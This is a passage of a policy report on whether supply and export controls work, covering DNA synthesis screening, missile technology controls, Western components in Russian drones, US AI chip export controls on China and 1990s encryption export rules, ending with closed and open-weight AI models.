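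Screening is also imperfect where it exists. Researchers who placed test orders have repeatedly found that a determined buyer could get hazardous material. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the evidence about screening comes from such tests and from models. No one can point to an attack that screening prevented.

### Does one country's mandate help if buyers can order abroad?

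Mehta and Hopkins think an American mandate would reach well beyond the United States, because American customers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and a foreign company that wants their business would have to screen. By this reasoning, American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. There is some evidence that this works. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington research institute IFP, mentions a German supplier that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

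The present policy gives foreign companies a weaker incentive to screen customers than a full mandate would. NTI notes that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen them all, but does not have to screen the private ones. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI therefore wants Congress to require every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers to screen them.

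A larger problem is that half of all orders does not represent half of the danger, because the figure describes customers who choose a supplier for its price, quality and speed, while somebody planning an attack would choose one for its lax checks. Zakaria and colleagues therefore see screening as a weakest-link problem, like Hirshleifer's sea wall. They add that suppliers who skip screening can charge less and deliver faster, so strict rules in one country may send business to lax companies elsewhere.

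IFP rejects this weakest-link argument. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars from the 1980s onwards. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. If would-be attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen, any order they place might lead the police to them.

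The comparison makes screening look more effective than it is. Professional thieves steal many cars, so even if only 2% of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 50 has a 64% chance of taking at least one that does (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Someone who wants a pathogen needs to succeed only once, which is the problem of single-holder harm again. IFP's target for 2030 is for 80% of suppliers to screen and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both figures held independently, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would meet effective screening 72% of the time. That would deter many people, but more than a quarter of first attempts would still get through.

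Regulation also makes it hard to keep secret which companies screen. Under the American policy, laboratories are supposed to buy from certified suppliers, so they need to know which ones are certified. IFP thinks national mandates help, because a buyer then has to assume that any company in the country may screen.

In IFP's own model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly only once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers take part. Of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, IFP places 25% in the United States, 11% in the European Union and 33% in China. Mandates in the United States and the European Union alone would cover 36%, below the threshold, and adding China would bring the total to 69%. An American mandate could still bring participation above the threshold if enough companies elsewhere screened voluntarily, but the argument most favourable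 to partial coverage depends heavily on what China does.

The cost to lawful users is a weaker objection to screening than to most export controls. IFP cites a study in which software cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, and an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. That estimate depends on a guess about how likely a man-made pandemic is.

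Some supporters of screening acknowledge that it may not be enough. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that recent advances in AI and laboratory methods have weakened existing protections. They add that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would move on to other measures. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Wang (2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University on the American policy. Gronvall calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. These would also help in a natural epidemic, and in an attack that used DNA from any country.

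### Missiles: Condor cancelled, Scuds sold

Seven rich countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They agree to refuse almost all exports of complete missiles that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of an early nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. They also agree to require export licences for the parts and tools used to make these missiles. China has promised to respect the regime's guidelines, but neither China nor North Korea is a member.

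The regime's best-known success was helping to stop Argentina's Condor II missile. The Argentine air force began developing the missile in the 1980s, with money from Egypt and Iraq and technology from West German and Italian companies. It would have flown about 1,000 kilometres. In 1988 American customs officers arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California, for trying to smuggle missile materials to Egypt. European governments tightened their controls, Egypt withdrew, and Argentina could not finish the missile alone. President Carlos Menem's government cancelled it in the early 1990s, had parts destroyed abroad, and joined the regime in 1993.

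Export controls were only part of the reason Argentina gave up Condor. The country had been through hyperinflation and could hardly afford a missile. The military dictatorship had fallen in 1983, and Menem wanted American goodwill and foreign investment more than he wanted a weapon. The controls made Condor slower and more expensive when the government was looking for reasons to stop. They would have had less effect on a leader willing to let the country go hungry to get the missile.

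North Korea had such leaders. It obtained a few Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt around 1980, learned to copy them, and was selling them to Iran by 1987. It later supplied Syria, Libya, Pakistan and others. The original seven suppliers' rules could not bind North Korea, which had never agreed to them and badly needed the money.

Other states could stop North Korean goods only where they had jurisdiction over them. In June 1999 Indian customs officers were able to board and search a North Korean freighter, the *Ku Wol San*, because it was in the Indian port of Kandla. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, recounts that it carried 13,000 tons of sugar and 148 crates marked as water purification machinery. The crates held machine tools, missile components and Scud blueprints, probably on their way to Pakistan. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the *So San* on the high seas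 with 15 North Korean Scuds hidden under cement. Yemen said it had bought them lawfully, and the United States let the ship go because it found no legal ground to keep the cargo.

Membership did not guarantee restraint either. Russia joined the regime in 1995, yet Russian companies went on helping Iran's missile programme. Ellis writes that the United States tried to improve enforcement by letting Russia launch up to 20 commercial satellites, at $50 million to $100 million each, and by sharing intelligence about suspect companies. Russia introduced catch-all controls in January 1998 and promised to investigate nine companies, but by January 1999, according to the American envoy, progress had stopped. The offer was worth up to $2 billion, but most of that would have gone to Russia's space industry rather than to the companies selling to Iran.

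Ellis concludes that traditional controls can slow such programmes, raise their cost and stigmatise them, but will not stop every country. In *Limiting the Proliferation of WMD Means of Delivery*, Chatelus, a former customs officer and weapons inspector, writes that North Korea and Pakistan started with imports and have become largely independent, although both still run into bottlenecks where controls are useful. He adds that the number of possible suppliers has grown. Missile makers can draw on space rockets, conventional weapons and ordinary manufacturing, much of which has moved to Asian countries whose export controls are new or weak. North Korea, which once copied Soviet rockets, now supplies Russia with missiles, and Russia has been firing them at Ukraine since the winter of 2023–24.

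### Western parts in Russian drones

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned the sale of many types of electronics to Russia. The United States used its foreign direct product rule to extend its ban to many chips made abroad. Ukrainian investigators have been taking captured weapons apart ever since, so the diversion of these goods to Russia is among the best-documented cases.

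By August 2026, Ukrainian investigators had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). In March, DroneXL (2026) reported 5,534 components from 190 systems in the same database. The total counts catalogue entries, so it rises whenever investigators take apart another kind of weapon and does not show whether Russia is importing more.

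Russia launched 549 missiles and drones on the night of 5 October 2025. The President of Ukraine's *Over 100,000 Foreign-Made Components Found in the Drones and Missiles* (2025) reports that they contained more than 100,000 foreign parts, an average of over 180 each. The Dutch technology site IO+ reports that the Geran-2, Russia's version of an Iranian attack drone, contains 294 foreign components when built at Russia's main drone factory, compared with 112 in an earlier model from another factory. Domestic production usually reduces dependence on foreign parts, but Russia became more dependent on them as it moved production home.

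Russia was also getting new parts rather than relying on old stocks. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said investigators had found parts made in Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United States, Taiwan and Britain in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Western-Made Components Discovered in Russian Drones*. *European components still found in Russian weapons* (Zander, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials say Western chips arrive through third countries, while European manufacturers insist that they follow the rules. Both may be right, because a manufacturer may sell to a distributor, who sells to a trader, who sells to another trader in a country without sanctions.

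Russia needs too few foreign parts for these drones for anyone to notice. IO+ says the factory aimed to build 3,000 drones a month by the end of 2025. At 294 foreign parts each, it would need fewer than 11 million parts a year. The world's chip industry ships around a trillion chips a year, so even if every part were a chip, Russia would need only about one in 100,000 of them for these drones.

Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), in *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards*, found that many of the parts Russia wanted were for sale on the open market and often fell outside the narrow definitions on control lists. They recommend catch-all rules and stricter checks on the final user, but admit that resale markets are even harder to police. Ukraine has tried to trace parts recovered from wreckage, and said in July 2026 that it had given partner countries hundreds of serial numbers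 so that manufacturers can identify who bought each part (President of Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers*, 2026).

A Ukrainian official quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026) said that newer drones contained virtually no Dutch components, and called this proof that work with partner governments was succeeding. But Russia is still flying drones, and Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that most of the identified parts in the newer, jet-powered Geran-4, including the engine, are Chinese. The Netherlands may have kept its own goods out of Russian weapons without depriving Russia of anything it could not replace.

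These counts don't measure what Russia paid or whether its drones got worse. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the price of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024, while the price of similar goods it sold elsewhere rose by about a tenth. A given budget therefore buys Russia fewer parts. But a drone is cheap compared with the missiles that often shoot it down, so Russia could pay double for the drone's electronics and still find the trade worthwhile. There is less evidence on quality. A Chinese substitute might fail more often than the European part it replaced, but establishing that would take systematic testing, and the Geran-4 is faster than its predecessors.

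### Common inputs and scarce skills

Much of the difference between these cases comes from how common a technology's inputs are and how much skill it takes to use them.

| Case | How common the input was | Skill needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor II | Scarce | High | Cancelled |
| North Korean missiles | Scarce, until it made its own | High, but learned over years | Built and exported |
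| Iraqi chemical weapons | Common chemicals, specialised plant | Moderate for a state | Built and used |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin | Common in Japan | Too high for the group | 22 deaths in two attacks |
| Chlorine in Syria | Very common | Low | Repeated attacks |
| Pathogens from synthetic DNA | Around 200 makers of gene-length DNA | High, perhaps falling | No known attack |
| Russian drones | Very common | Low for an industrial state | Mass production |

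Supply controls were most effective where a few companies made something essential and the buyer needed their help. They were least effective against chlorine and drone parts. However, Condor and the North Korean missile programs required similar inputs and skills but ended in opposite ways, because the governments differed in how much they wanted a missile and how long they were prepared to keep trying.

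Aum Shinrikyo had money and lawful access to everything it needed, and its lack of skill protected the public better than any rule did. That protection costs nothing and doesn't depend on foreign governments' cooperation, but no government controls it. IFP expects AI to let many more people do complicated biology. If IFP is right, DNA synthesis will require less skill, bringing it closer to chlorine in the table, though its inputs will remain much scarcer. Suppliers' checks on their customers will then have to provide the protection that lack of skill has provided until now.

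## Whether chip export controls hold China back or speed up its own industry

The chips that train advanced AI models are a chokepoint, an input that is essential, hard to replace and made by few suppliers. Most of those suppliers are in the United States or in countries that usually cooperate with it. The chips in Russia's attack drones, by contrast, are ordinary parts that many companies make and anyone can order. If export controls can hold back a determined state, they have a better chance with AI chips than with almost anything else.

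### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips but makes none of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. To print the finest circuits, a factory needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. American companies sell much of the other chipmaking equipment and most chip-design software.

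China has its own companies at most of these stages. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT makes memory. But ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the sale. SMIC instead uses older machines that have to print a single layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

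Ordinary export controls apply to goods leaving the United States, but Nvidia's chips ship from Taiwan. Washington therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced chips, as worded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, applies American export law to a foreign-made item if it meets two conditions. The item must be made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose key equipment derives from them, and it must be going to a destination the rule covers.

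Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese factory. No American takes part, and the chip never enters the United States. But the factory uses American machines and design software, so it needs the US government's permission to deliver the chip. Since every factory that makes high-end chips depends on some American tools, the rule covers nearly all such chips.

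Under the *Lotus* rule, American officials cannot seize chips from a Taiwanese factory. But they can stop American companies from supplying and repairing the factory's machines, and TSMC would lose its biggest customers if it defied the controls. Foreign governments have also cooperated more than they did over Soviet gas equipment in 1982. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own licence requirements for advanced chip-making machines in 2023.

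### Four years of tightening and reversals

The US chip export controls date from October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, one part restricts advanced chips and the other restricts the equipment for making them. The controls apply to Chinese companies as well as the army. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* attributes this to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes the best commercial AI available to the army, so a ban on military buyers alone would not work.

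The first export controls restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, which left a gap because manufacturers could understate that speed or make it adjustable after the sale, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Nvidia sold Chinese customers chips with slower links until October 2023, when the Commerce Department tightened the limits. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and wrote new foreign direct product rules for chip-making equipment.

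Under President Trump the policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, and in July it relented. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal by saying Washington had to resume chip sales to get China to resume shipments of essential materials, one of China's own chokepoints.

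In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. The conditions cap a product's sales to China at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. But Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200, as it had restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. The controls of the past four years therefore include several different policies, and since 2025 China itself has imposed some of the restrictions.

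### Smuggled chips

Selling a smuggled Nvidia chip is not a crime in China. In 2024 reporters from two American newspapers each found between 70 and 100 dealers offering restricted chips there, and some described orders of hundreds or thousands of chips.

The most thorough estimate of chip smuggling into China is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. It counts chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (first shipped in 2022) that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

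Criminal cases and press investigations account for about 282,000 of these, and two unproven cases make up nine-tenths of those. In the larger case, American prosecutors charged several people at Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and most of the rest also went there.

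The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has established in court where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch's model allows that none may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are now asking whether American officials mishandled the inquiry. In a third case, a company called Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s, a far smaller figure that is supported by a plea deal.

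Epoch estimates the total from the known cases by assuming that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of diverted chips, a figure it bases partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, so this assumption alone could change the total eightfold. A separate estimate, which multiplies the number of dealers by their likely sales, is about 700,000. This gives the first estimate some support, but both methods draw on many of the same press reports.

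Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of enforcement. But 660,000 is only about as much computing power as one American company, xAI, had at the time. Buyers also pay a premium for smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* gives a price of about $330,000 for a server with eight H200s, 50% more than Nvidia's price for China. Part of that premium exists because Chinese customs officers were holding H200s at the border.

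### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use advanced chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company with headquarters in China did need a licence to receive advanced chips at its own data centre in Malaysia, and official guidance reaffirmed this in 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), but the company could lawfully rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

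Estimates of how much computing power China rents are rough. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) repeats figures from the *South China Morning Post* that put remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million expected by the end of 2027. If these figures are even roughly right, China now gets more computing power around the controls by renting than by smuggling.

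ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rentals. A second ChinaTalk article reached nearly the same total by estimating how much computing China's AI companies need. It was published a day after the first and relies on a good deal of acknowledged guesswork, so the agreement is not strong confirmation.

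Washington has more leverage over rented chips than over smuggled ones, which are permanently out of its reach. The owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, and usually has a reason to cooperate with Washington because it wants to buy more chips from Nvidia.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses that advantage. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final" rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

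Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips or more needed to train a leading model. The rule combines the performance of data centres that are linked to work as one, but a Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 chips from each of many unconnected owners. Those chips would be enough to run finished models for its customers but very awkward to use for training a new one.

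The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre in Johor bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, it must then get a licence, even if it was not the original importer. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

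A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The bureau says it may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions. That threat gives Indonesia's government a reason to help enforce American law, even though it has no duty to do so.

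Two weaknesses are already visible. A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and a Chinese company can hide behind the same kind of front companies that smugglers use. The legal basis for the new duty is also less secure than it might be. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says many people saw a gap in the bureau's existing powers. The bureau did not wait for the bill to become law, and attached the duty to the chips rather than to the rental service. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's assertions about earlier data centre deals "contestable".

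The rule was also unusual in who drafted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If the bureau's officials had little part in writing the rule, they may find it harder to apply.

### What Huawei can make

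A determined state that can neither buy nor rent enough chips will try to make them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The full Epoch AI report behind that summary gives these figures for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
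| Total in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which is two generations old. Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting thousands of chips into one system, but data then has to cross shared and sometimes crowded links.

Even the 880,000 overstates what China can make alone. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 ban, and have smuggled in more since. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Of the 1.5 million chips, half will use a slower kind of memory and only about 240,000 will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest depend on the stockpile or smuggling.

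With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but several times all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has now. A government that wanted AI for designing weapons might care more about the second comparison. It would not need to match Nvidia's output to design them, and Chinese AI models already trail the American frontier by much less than Chinese chips do.

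### One data centre seen from above

The effect of the shortage shows up at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

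The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028. The American sites will also have grown by then.

Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to export controls. Data centre capacity gives this some support, since China seems to be shorter of chips than of places to put them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds, while the United States will have 56 by the end of the year. China thus has more than 40% as much capacity as the United States, but Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

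Money could explain some of the difference. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports Chinese plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years. The largest American cloud companies are spending more than that in 2026 alone. Even without controls, China would probably have fewer AI chips than the United States. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips.

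### Nvidia's lost market

Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a huge market. The most quoted figure comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who said at an investors' event in October 2025 that the company's share of Chinese sales of advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang was campaigning for looser rules, and the figure leaves out smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

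Shipments are a better guide. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, compared with Huawei's 200,000. In 2025 Huawei made about 800,000. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reports that several smaller Chinese companies also shipped sizeable numbers, and finds them competitive at running finished models but not at training new ones.

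American controls are only one cause of this growth. Huawei also gained from Beijing's restrictions on the H20 and H200. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. In 2014 it set up a large state fund to build one, and in 2018 Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software.

The experience of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, shows both Huawei's progress and its remaining shortcomings. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia, which would be half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. At half an H100 each, they would amount to 80,000 H100-equivalents, about the same computing power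 as Horinger.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train some. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others.

If the controls backfire, it will most likely be through software. Nvidia's programming tools are good largely because the best AI companies have spent years finding their faults. Chinese developers would have little reason to do the same for Huawei if they could buy Nvidia chips freely. Because they cannot, they report faults in Huawei's tools, and Huawei fixes them. Epoch thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, although Huawei's software is still years behind. The November rule may add to this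 effect, because Chinese developers that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia did not need Huawei's tools either.

Extra demand would not let Huawei make more chips this year, because it is already short of memory. The demand might persuade investors to build more memory factories, but those would take several years to affect supply. For now, the controls deprive China of foreign chips that Huawei cannot replace, and any benefit to Huawei comes later.

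### China without the controls

Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of what China would have built without the controls. The closest attempts estimate how much computing power H200 exports would add. The Institute for Progress calculates that the January 2026 rule could allow up to a million of these chips into China, providing about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

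The first comparison looks too high when set against Epoch's later work. A million H200s amount to about a million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than the 880,000 that Epoch expects from Huawei alone. The Institute for Progress may have left out chips that contain foreign memory. Either way, one year of licensed sales could at least match Huawei's output.

By a rough calculation, the controls have cut China's foreign supply of computing power by about two-thirds. In 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted countries had been providing 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. If Chinese buyers had taken a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have received 4.6 million H100-equivalents. With controls, they might get about 1.5 million from abroad, made up of 480,000 from smuggled chips, if smuggling continues at its 2025 rate, and another 1 million from rented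 access.

A fifth may be too high, because American companies have increased their spending so fast since 2023. If Chinese buyers had taken only a tenth, they would have received 2.3 million, and the cut would be about a third. To test the backfire argument, we can assume that Huawei would have made nothing without the controls, so that all 880,000 of its H100-equivalents count as their result. China would then have 2.4 million with the controls. That is about half of the 4.6 million it would have had without them if its buyers had taken a fifth, but slightly more than the 2.3 million if they had taken a tenth. Huawei was already making AI chips before 2022, so this assumption probably makes the controls look less effective than they were.

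Without the controls, Huawei might also have made better chips, and fewer factories might have opened in China. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until 2020, when the United States used an earlier foreign direct product rule to end those sales. With TSMC's newest processes and South Korean memory, Huawei's chips could have come much closer to Nvidia's in performance. But they would have come from Taiwan, and Washington could have cut off the supply at any time.

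## Whether one country can control software and AI model weights

Software is harder to contain than chips. Each chip smuggled into China adds only one to its supply, but once a single copy of a program has crossed the border, anyone can copy it again at almost no cost. A control that stops 99 smugglers out of 100 could leave a country very short of chips, but it would do almost nothing to keep out a program. The United States learned this in the 1990s, when it tried to limit the export of encryption.

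### When encryption was a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, American law classed most such software as a munition, like tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reviewed the applications. In practice, mass-market products could get quick approval only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

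A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to crack a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all on the same machines would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

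But foreigners could already get strong encryption for free. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and people abroad soon had copies. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the next version, which used a Swiss cipher, and released it from outside the United States. American customs officers investigated Zimmermann for about three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

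The rules also treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing encryption code could leave the country freely, but that a floppy disk holding the same code needed a licence. In 1997 PGP's publishers used this difference to send a new version to Europe as printed books totalling about 6,000 pages, which volunteers there scanned back into a working program.

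Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued, challenging the licensing system. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one in his favour, holding that source code is a form of speech and that the government could not require permission before he published it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

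Foreign companies had meanwhile filled the gap, a clear case of foreign availability. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. Eric Young, an Australian programmer, had written a free, full-strength version of the software that secures web connections, and its successor, OpenSSL, came to run on web servers worldwide.

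The US government loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit keys for companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 a privacy group built a machine for under $250,000 that cracked a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers could also publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

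### What the encryption controls delayed

Anyone determined to get strong encryption could do so despite the controls, but the controls did affect people who gave the matter no thought. Most customers use whatever comes with their browser or office software, and for roughly five years the browser that came with a computer sold abroad offered only 40-bit keys. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It recommended relaxing them gradually rather than abolishing them.

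How much the NSA learned in those years is secret, so nobody outside the government can say whether the delay was worthwhile. The delay probably helped most against careless targets, including some terrorists and foreign officials.

The committee also found that the controls had weakened encryption inside the United States. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so some sold the weak one to everybody. Many Americans used the export version of Netscape because it was easier to download.

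Some of the damage appeared in 2015, 15 years after American law stopped requiring weak keys. Researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many web servers and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which their software still supported. Breaking a server's 512-bit key took about $100 of rented computing, and the researchers demonstrated the attack, called FREAK, on the NSA's public website.

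### Closed models and open-weight models

An AI model is also software, but its developer can let people use it without giving them a copy. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, while the weights, the trained numbers that make the model work, stay on those computers. A government with jurisdiction over the developer can order it to check customers' identities, refuse certain requests or switch the model off, none of which Zimmermann could do with PGP once other people had copies.

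Users of an open-weight model have the weights, so they can strip out the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model where nobody is watching. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, an article from The Decoder, quotes the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on the "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" this creates. AISI also lists benefits. A hospital, for instance, could run such a model without sending patients' data to anyone, and the developer could not withdraw it later.

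The largest of these models are not very large as files. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive with room for 1.1 terabytes. Running the model takes a server full of expensive chips, so chip controls can still limit how many copies someone runs at once.

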